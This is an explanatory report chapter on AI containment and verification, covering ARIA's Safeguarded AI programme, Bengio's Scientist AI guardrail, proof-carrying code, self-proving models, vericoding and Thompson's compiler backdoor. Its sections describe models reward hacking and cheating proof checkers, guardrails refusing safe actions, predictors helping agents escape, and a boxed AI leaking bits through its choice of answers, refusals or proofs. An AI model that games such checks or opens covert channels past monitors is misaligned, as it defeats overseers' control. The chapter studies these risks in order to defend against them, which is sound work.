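The third part was to apply the gatekeeper to real problems, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams were working on methods for this by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA presents the team's work as a success, but does not report a proved safety bound for a real supply chain.

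### Two cancellations

ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

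This was a good reason not to pay for a specialised model that general ones would soon match. But it also means the programme relies on models from companies whose governance ARIA doesn't control. A proof checker would not catch a subtle mistake in a specification that such a model helped to write. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

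In the first half of 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase for physical applications but let existing projects finish. It had wanted to show that using AI through a gatekeeper was much less risky than using it through a general chat service. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one model offers little protection if an attacker can use an equally capable model without one.

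Neither decision followed a failed attempt to build a gatekeeper, so the cancellations are not evidence that the design cannot work. But they removed the phase most likely to test Dickson's objections on real physical systems. One critic had already replied to Ammann that the approach was "vaporware" and that he would love to see a demonstration project, but there has not yet been one on the scale ARIA first planned.

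### Tools and cybersecurity

Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme in 2026, and Ammann succeeded him as director. Her May 2026 plan moves the £18 million to the tools. It also drops the original political aim, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents write software and other designs that come with proofs.

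The tools would let many agents build on each other's work without trusting each other. In the planned database, an agent could add a theorem only with a proof that the checker accepts. Ammann expects that most of what still has to be trusted will be in the specifications and assumptions, so people would concentrate on those. Another group of projects is about who should decide which risks are acceptable.

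The programme puts cybersecurity first partly because it is urgent. ARIA points out that defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works, and AI is making flaws easier to find. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. DARPA's tests of verified helicopter software also gave him a precedent. In November 2025, his preferred first project was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

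Software also avoids the most difficult modelling problems, such as modelling the human body. When Dalrymple and colleagues apply their design to translating code between programming languages, the world model contains only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In 2024, Dickson recommended more work on verified code. The programme has since moved towards the kind of project he thought feasible, although ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the pace of AI and the lack of consensus.

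ARIA opened its first cybersecurity competition in 2026, with one track for teams that build verified components and another for attackers who test them. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, it offered £20 million and planned to run the projects in eight-week sprints so that teams could keep adjusting their goals. By mid-October it had chosen eight projects, which will receive £22 million in total. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Containing agents is close to the programme's original purpose, while protecting Android code would defend people against attacks by uncontained AI systems.

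A further round opened on 4 September, and Innovate UK Business Connect advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. ARIA promised to notify applicants by 30 November, but on 2 December its programme page listed no winners and no results from the eight projects. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to hold another competition that year for applications beyond cybersecurity.

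## Scientist AI as a guardrail

ARIA's gatekeeper would have needed a world model that people had written or audited, which is hard to produce for anything as complicated as a human body. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wants a machine to learn the model from data instead. A neural network would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio calls the system Scientist AI because it would try to explain the world without having any goals in it.

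### Three theories about one action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how cautious such a guardrail has to be. It describes a hypothetical committee whose members hold different theories, all of which fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the other estimates can outweigh the correct one. If it always adopts the highest estimate, one member with a far-fetched theory can block everything. The guardrail therefore has to consider how plausible each theory is.

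Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After the system has seen data D, the theory's posterior weight is

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),

where P(D | τ) is the probability that the theory gave to the data, and ∝ means that the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software update at a power station, and there are three theories about what the update does.

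| Theory | Prior weight | Probability of the data | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Posterior weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: it fixes a display | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| B: it also delays alarms | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.006 |
| C: it disables a safety valve | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.0466, so the average estimate of harm is 4.66 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the update. The cautious rule instead uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest number in the last column. This is theory C, at 40 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the update.

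The cautious guardrail has refused a harmless update if A is true, while the averaging guardrail has allowed an action with a 40 per cent chance of harm if C is true. More data can resolve this disagreement. If further tests cut C's weight to 0.01, its product would fall to 0.004, below B's, so the cautious estimate would be 2 per cent and the update could go ahead.

### Bounds with and without independent data

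Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from a process that never changes, and that the true theory is among the candidates. They prove that after some number of observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate.

The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. Let w and h be its weight and its probability of harm, and let w′ and h′ be those of the cautious theory. Then w ≥ w′, and w′h′ ≥ wh because the cautious theory has the largest product. So wh′ ≥ w′h′ ≥ wh, which means h′ ≥ h.

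The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. In the example, if C is the true theory, it still has the smallest weight, so the proof does not yet apply. The guardrail picked C anyway, but this wasn't guaranteed.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If C is true, its prior weight is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its weight never falls below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

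The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is still plausible and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

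With α = 0.2, the guardrail keeps A and B but drops C, so it estimates a 2 per cent risk and allows the update. To get a 95 per cent guarantee that covers C, the operators need α below 0.01. The guardrail then keeps C and blocks the update.

This guarantee becomes less practical when there are many theories, because each one starts with a small weight. If the true theory started at one in a million, α would have to be below one in 20 million. The guardrail would then have to include theories with almost no support, some of which would predict harm from harmless actions. The operators also don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess its prior weight.

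### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers on a machine. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features raise the reward. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all the theories have equal prior weight. If a reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The levers with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as in a business where profit conflicts with safety.

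The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices for each guardrail. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely refused anything and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, the guardrail refused almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that averaged over the theories. The rule for independent data was also very conservative.

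Bengio and colleagues report explosions and rewards, but not how often the guardrails refused safe actions. The results still suggest that keeping the guarantee means refusing many safe actions. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is smaller than that, and very small values of α led to almost constant refusals. With larger values, the risk estimates were often too high as well, but mostly for the safer actions. They were usually too low for actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

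The risk limit for each action also matters. Even a guardrail using the true theory often let the machine explode when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action. Over 25 actions at that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the system evidence against theories that predict harm from nearly every action.

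### Can a predictor lack goals?

These bounds are of little use if the predictor misreports its estimates. A predictor with the goal of helping an agent escape could rate the agent's actions as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that today's models may acquire goals in two ways. Models learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which encourages them to influence people. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, gives flattery as an example of this influence in *The Case for Scientist AI*.

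To avoid the first problem, Scientist AI's designers would record most text in the training data as something that somebody said. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The predictor would have to explain why the Society made this claim, and would separately estimate whether it is true. It would treat a character's plea not to be switched off as evidence about the character instead of a style to copy.

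To avoid the second problem, developers would score the predictor only against a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people read its answers. It could predict the consequences of its answers, but training would not reward it for causing them. This is also a reply to the objection that any system that reliably picks correct answers has a goal. If that goal is to match existing data, gaining power would not help achieve it.

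When a forecast can affect the outcome, more than one forecast may be accurate. A bank might fail if the system predicts failure and survive if it predicts survival. A system with preferences could choose the forecast that leads to the outcome it prefers. In Scientist AI, separate code that people can audit would choose instead, for example by picking the forecast that leads to less harm.

Bengio and colleagues express the lack of preferences as a symmetry, in which training must treat equally likely futures alike. This rules out many goals but not all. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and published predictions influence its direction. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't steer the number towards 5, because swapping the directions would turn that goal into −5. But it could still steer the number towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

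It is also a requirement on the training process, and a trained network could still have goals that nobody rewarded. The paper's main theorem addresses this possibility. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

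The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 risky messages each, so the guardrail must misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1 predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make them all.

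They offer this figure only as an illustration, and it is probably far too optimistic. A network that had learned the single rule "rate this chatbot as safe" would make all 10,000 mistakes at once. They expect C to be small because training never rewards danger, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors and show that R is too large, but a failed search would not prove that R is small.

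### Who decides what counts as harm

Someone still has to specify what the guardrail should prevent, but Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers don't need to write a formal rule. The system could learn from data about harm, or from an instruction in ordinary language, and treat each possible meaning as part of a theory. For example, an instruction that forbids damage to a river might or might not cover a slight warming of the water. A cautious guardrail would block an action that would warm the water if the stricter reading was plausible enough.

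The same approach could help when an agent tampers with the evidence. The theory that a sensor detects harm and the theory that it only records harm make the same predictions until the sensor fails. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories and can then block the first attempt to disable the sensor, if tampering is harm under the true theory.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but argue that the designers' definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training. This is a good reply to concerns about the predictor's own goals, but it doesn't cover the agent behind the guardrail, which may search for harmful actions that the definition misses.

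The 2026 design measures an increase in risk by comparing the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the proposed output. An output that raises the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent increases the log-odds by 2.3, while one that raises it from 40 to 80 per cent increases them by only 1.8. A limit of 2 would block the first output and allow the second, so designers have to consider how high the risk already is when they set the limit.

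### A network that only approximates

A computer can easily weigh three theories, but not every possible theory of the world. Scientist AI would therefore use a neural network trained to estimate the result. The network will make errors, so Bengio and colleagues would add a safety margin. If the estimate is always within 2 percentage points of the ideal one, a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit can block everything estimated at above 3 per cent. The system should also decline to answer when it is very uncertain.

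But their accuracy argument covers only most of the questions the system meets in use, and it assumes enough data and computing power. An agent looking for the guardrail's mistakes could concentrate on the rare questions where the network is confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, and in 2026 their safety argument still excluded deliberately misleading questions. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes. Even the ideal estimate could miss a danger if the data contained too little evidence of it.

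Small risks can also add up over many actions, as they did for the exploding machine. Operators could give the agent a total risk budget, but the 2026 paper leaves the design of such budgets to future work.

### Trusting the guardrail

The guardrail is part of the trusted base, and it is much harder to inspect than a proof checker of a few hundred lines. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Operators would therefore rely on one powerful neural network to control another.

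Bengio and colleagues reply that people can inspect the predictor's reasoning. A component called the Explainer proposes readable intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities. The network might still use information that never appears in these statements, a problem that Bengio and colleagues concede they have only partly solved.

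*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. For example, a fixed payment limit would still hold if the predictor wrongly approved a payment. Such controls reduce reliance on the predictor, but they help least with open-ended actions, where operators would most want a learned guardrail.

The people who run the system could also misuse it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) explains how to turn the predictor into an agent. Somebody asks it which action would best achieve a goal, carries out the action, reports the result and asks again. The combined system then has a goal, even if the predictor itself still has none. Bengio therefore wants strong governance alongside the technical work, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

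### LawZero's work in 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World reports its funding as $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports $40 million, which may be in Canadian dollars. LawZero's main publication on Scientist AI in 2026 was the theoretical paper on the disinterested predictor, which leaves experimental tests to future work. The paper sets requirements for converting text into attributed claims but does not provide a finished method.

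In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, which tested existing language models rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence. The models could tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish a disturbance that developers use in training from one that developers sometimes use when running a finished model. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training. This is useful evidence about a risk, but it doesn't show whether a predictor without goals would work.

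The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Adapting an existing language model may be the quickest way to build one, but the 2026 safety argument would not cover the resulting guardrail. That argument requires a predictor trained only on the converted data, and existing language models have already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting such a model as an experiment, to test whether their training method makes it safer and better at reasoning.

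## Answers that carry their own proof

Bengio's guardrail has to be about as capable as the agent it monitors, because it must independently predict what the agent's actions would do. The checker can be much simpler if the AI system has to supply a proof with every answer, because a small program can check a proof even if finding it took superhuman ability.

Factoring a number is also harder than checking the answer. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Nobody knows a method that would factor the product of two 300-digit primes in a reasonable time on today's computers, but a laptop could check the factors almost instantly.

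### Programs with a proof attached

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Packet filters run fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty one could overwrite anything. Linux's eBPF verifier has to work out for itself whether such a program is safe, but Necula and Lee give that work to the program's author:

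1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the message and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards, so it always finishes.
2. A standard procedure turns the filter's instructions into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the filter.
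4. The kernel works out the formula again from the instructions it received, checks the proof against it, and then runs the filter without further checks.

Suppose a filter reads the data that starts at byte 80 of a message. The formula then includes the condition n > 80, where n is the message's length. The policy guarantees only that n is at least 64, so nobody can prove that condition. If the filter's author adds an instruction before the read that rejects messages of 80 bytes or fewer, the condition becomes "if n > 80, then n > 80", which is easy to prove.

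The kernel recalculates the formula in case somebody has changed the filter since the author proved it safe. Changing the filter's instructions usually changes the formula, so the old proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered filter is also safe.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their software took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and the kernel took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds to check one. The checker was about five pages of C code. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones that the kernel interpreted and checked as they ran. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after about 1,200 messages, or just over a second of traffic on their network.

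The trusted base includes the checker, the procedure that produces the formula, and the policy, together with its description of the processor. The policy covers only some kinds of harm. For example, a useless filter that discards every message would pass.

Finding the proofs was the main difficulty. Necula and Lee's software sometimes got stuck until a person supplied a fact about arithmetic, and Necula doubted that the approach would work for programs of realistic size. He was also cautious about the claim that checking proofs is much easier than generating them, which he described as a belief.

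### Models that prove each answer

Suppose a language model gets 90 per cent of algebra questions right. A student who asks it one question can't tell whether the answer is one of the wrong ones. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with self-proving models, which are trained to prove each answer to a verifier, a program that people have written for that type of question.

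They tested this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and the model proves it by supplying two more numbers, 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that

3 × 30 + (−2) × 42 = 6.

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A model that wrongly answered 3 could not produce a valid proof, because adding multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

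Some proofs, called interactive proofs, require an exchange between the prover and the checker. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend claims that they have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

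Amit and colleagues require two properties of the verifier:

- Completeness means that some prover can always get the verifier to accept the correct answer.
- Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer with a probability above a small number, s.

Soundness holds for every question and every prover, including one that knows the verifier's code. The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only as an average over a given mix of questions. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers to that mix, at least a share β − s of all its answers are correct. On harder questions the model may fail to prove its answers more often, but the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is still at most s.

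For greatest common divisors, s is 0. Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and some of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

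A user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected about 40 per cent of the second model's answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Showing the model some of the working cut that share to 4 per cent. Rewards helped less and took much longer, but they don't require finished proofs for training.

The experiment involved a single easy task. Amit and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each task and a precise definition of a correct answer. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of mathematical problems, but producing them may take an impractical amount of computing. Researchers have therefore developed "doubly efficient" proofs, which keep the work manageable for both the prover and the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which received support from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, proposes using them for AI safety.

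### Only one best answer

An AI system can hide a message in an answer even if it proves that the answer is correct. Dalrymple describes a remedy in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build a suitable containment vessel. His design keeps a superintelligent system in a box and gives it problems written in the formal language of a world model. The system may answer only if it proves that its answer is the single best one.

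Suppose engineers ask for a face mask with a given cost, weight and filtering efficiency, and 1,024 designs meet the requirements equally well. The system's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, as much as an answer that a low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of 1,024. An accomplice who knew the code could read those bits from the finished mask. Real designs leave the system far more freedom. If it could choose between two options for each of 1,000 small details without affecting performance, its choices could carry 1,000 bits.

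Dalrymple would remove this freedom with a ranked list of about 50 tiebreakers, many of which the engineers don't care about, such as a smoother surface or more uniform curvature. Suppose the first tiebreaker is weight, and 64 of the 1,024 designs share the lowest weight. The choice among them carries 6 bits. If the next tiebreaker leaves four designs, the choice carries 2 bits, and if the one after that leaves only one, it carries none.

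The ranking matters because one mask could be lighter and another smoother. A computer compares two designs on the first criterion and moves to the next only if they tie. A design is the single best one if it beats every other permitted design on the highest-ranked criterion on which they differ.

A low-bandwidth oracle has to keep its answers short, but a unique answer can be any length because the question has already determined it. However, the proof is much harder. The system can show that a 90-gram mask meets the requirements by examining that mask alone, but to show that it is the lightest, it has to rule out every lighter design. If it finds an excellent mask but can't prove that the mask is the best, the engineers get nothing.

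Dalrymple argues that a unique answer gives the system no power, since it can only provide the answer or withhold it. But a pattern of refusals can carry a message. Over 20 questions, a system that chooses which ones to answer can produce 2^20 patterns, enough to carry 20 bits. If the operators stop for good at the first refusal, there are only 21 possible outcomes, which carry less than 5 bits. The operators would also have to release answers at fixed times so that delays carried no information.

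The AI could also send information through its choice of proof, because the same statement can have many valid proofs. To prevent this, the operators could delete the proof after the checker has read it, without letting anyone else see it. People would lose little, since Dalrymple expects such proofs to be too complicated to understand. The checker would still have to be free of flaws that a proof could be designed to exploit.

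Dalrymple thinks the container is the easy part, and that people could build one that a superintelligence couldn't escape for at least 20 or 30 years. The sandbox breaches of 2026 make this look optimistic, although none of those sandboxes is known to have been formally verified.

He estimates that 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write a specification with a unique solution. This is a personal guess, given without a calculation or list of industries, and it assumes that people have enough time to write the specifications. Like Ammann, he considers supply chains and power grids promising, along with aerospace and drug manufacturing. A newspaper article or a lesson plan has no provably best version, and even at the top of his range, 88 per cent of the economy would be outside the design.

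Dalrymple also thinks the design will arrive too late to prevent the release of dangerous AI. He expects useful world-modelling tools at the end of 2027, but says a strategy that relied on them would need them already. He now hopes well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to each other and cooperate against badly behaved ones.

### Programs that AI writes and proves

Answers with proofs are most developed in software, since proofs about programs often need no model of the outside world. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write both a program and a proof that it meets the specification. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", which produces code that may have bugs from a description in ordinary language.

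One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. The model can use any method it can prove correct. For most tasks it had five attempts, and it received the error messages after each failure.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and Bursuc and colleagues kept 10,868 for their experiments after quality checks.

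| Language | Specifications collected | Kept for experiments | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

The rates don't show how much harder one language is than another, because the tasks differ. Nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks come from a collection that the other two languages lack. Dafny and Verus also use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them.

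These results date from September 2025, and newer models probably do better. In the preceding year, models' success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent when they only had to prove existing Dafny programs correct. Researchers are also moving on to larger programs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes how the VeriStruct system verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules, each implementing a complete data structure. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark and another in which models complete and repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase.

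Models sometimes cheat on these tasks. In Lean, for example, a model can write "sorry" in place of a proof, as in Isabelle. Bursuc and colleagues therefore searched each submission for known tricks before running the proof checker. Some tasks also had ordinary tests, which the researchers hid from the models so that no model could write a program that passed only those tests.

This kind of cheating also matters for training. Amit and colleagues point out that developers now widely train large models by rewarding answers that a program accepts. Dalrymple advises against such training because a model rewarded only for passing tests can learn to pass them by deception. His objection is much stronger for an ordinary set of tests than for the divisor verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker is somewhere in between, because it can rule out false proofs, but a model can still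 earn the reward by exploiting a gap in the specification.

Bursuc and colleagues found such gaps in their own benchmark. In a random sample of translated specifications, a handful had trivial solutions, some because a language model had lost part of the meaning in translation and others because the original human author had left something out.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating what people want into specifications that a computer can check. This step is still needed when proofs are easy to produce, because a request in ordinary language can have several meanings. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean returning 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. An AI system could prove a program correct under either reading, but only the user knows which reading is right.

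A specification can also miss part of a request that everybody understands. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- No element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions. A proof that this program meets the specification would be correct, even though the program never finds a common element. The specification should also have required the result to include every element that is in both lists.

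An automated method found the mistake by testing the specification before anyone had written a program. It takes an example with a known correct result, changes the result, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed result. Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct result is 2, 3. The table shows four wrong results.

| Wrong result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
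|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

Like Moon and Varshney's check with inserted mistakes, this method depends on a person or program choosing the right mistakes. Across the full evaluation, the automated method found three specifications that reviewers had rated wrongly and two that were inconsistent.

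Users can also help without reading a formal language. TiCoder generates several programs from the same request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those cases. If the request is to find the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so the gain may differ on large programs.

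These methods need somebody who can recognise the right answer in at least a few cases. That is easy for short lists but much harder for Dalrymple's masks, because the engineers are asking for a design they could not find themselves. If their specification rewards filtering but omits the wearer's need to breathe, the highest-scoring mask might be a sheet of plastic, and the system could prove that no other design scores higher. Once somebody thinks of the plastic sheet, the engineers can add it to the designs the specification must reject.

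## Why some researchers say trust cannot be removed

A valid proof protects nobody if the specification is wrong, as a proof that a plastic sheet is the best mask would be, so engineers still depend on whoever wrote and reviewed the specification. Some researchers conclude that containment and verification only change who or what must be trusted. Others object that these methods apply to too little useful work, protect only against the systems they are used on, or give a capable AI a reason to fight back.

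### A compiler with a hidden password

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a program can have a flaw that appears nowhere in its source code, the text that programmers write and review. He attacked a compiler in three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second valid password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
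2. He added another change. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source code, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, the source code of the compiler and the login program looked clean, but every new version of the compiler still added the password. Reviewing the source code would not reveal it, and a proof about that code would still hold. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He could have attacked the hardware's built-in instructions instead, where a flaw would be almost impossible to detect. In his subtitle, he suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

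The same regress affects any guarantee about an AI system, because someone has to vouch for every layer the guarantee depends on, from the specification down to the hardware.

Engineers can check some of these layers. The seL4 team's tool compares the compiled kernel with its C code, so it should expose anything a compiler had added. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes another method, diverse double-compiling. A bank that suspects its compiler can compile that compiler's clean source code with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with either compiler, the final program should match the bank's compiler bit for bit. A hidden password would make the two differ, unless both suppliers' compilers contained the same one. The bank no longer has to trust either supplier completely, but it must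 trust the program that compares the bits.

Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, drew a different lesson from the attack than Thompson's subtitle does, arguing that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. Containment applies this idea to AI.

Nobody can reduce the trusted base to nothing, but a small one is much easier to examine than a powerful AI. Several teams can read a proof checker of a few hundred lines, or write their own and compare the results. If they find a mistake, they can correct it and recheck all the old proofs. Nobody can read a large model's billions of weights this way, and the model may behave differently while people examine it.

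This reply is strong for software but weaker for the physical world, where the trusted base includes a world model. Dalrymple estimated in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution that auditing the science behind a large world model could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. He thinks such an audit is possible because good scientific theories tend to be short, unlike good engineering designs, which can be too complicated for anyone to understand. But no single person could audit all of it, so each scientist would have to trust the others.

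### Work that needs discretion

People often want an assistant to handle situations that no specification mentions. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) gives the example of a parent who asks a child to post an important letter in the box on the corner, but the authorities have sealed the box. The parent expects the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or go too far looking for another box, although nobody told her this. For Baier, trusting someone means letting them look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it.

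A system that could only follow the instruction would fail at the sealed box. CaMeL's agents failed in a similar way when a task needed a step that their programs did not contain. A programmer can add a rule about sealed boxes, but that rule won't cover the next unexpected problem.

Rules can also prevent good service. Baier describes village postmen who took an interest in her mail, learned of her travel plans from it, and delivered letters to her new address without instructions. A strict rule against reading postcards would have protected her privacy, but her letters might then have gone to the wrong house.

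One reply is that operators can leave a decision to the AI while limiting the damage it can do. A bank could let an agent buy whatever office supplies it thinks best, up to £500 a day. Human trust has limits too. In Baier's example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded what the parents entrusted to her, however kind her intentions.

Such limits work when the harm can be measured at the boundary, as it can with money. They help less with medical advice or teaching, where the harm comes from what the words mean. Baier points out that the most important things people entrust to others need more than to be left alone. A surgeon who never operates does no damage but leaves the patient ill. The surgeon's discretion also makes it harder for the patient to tell an honest misjudgement from carelessness or malice.

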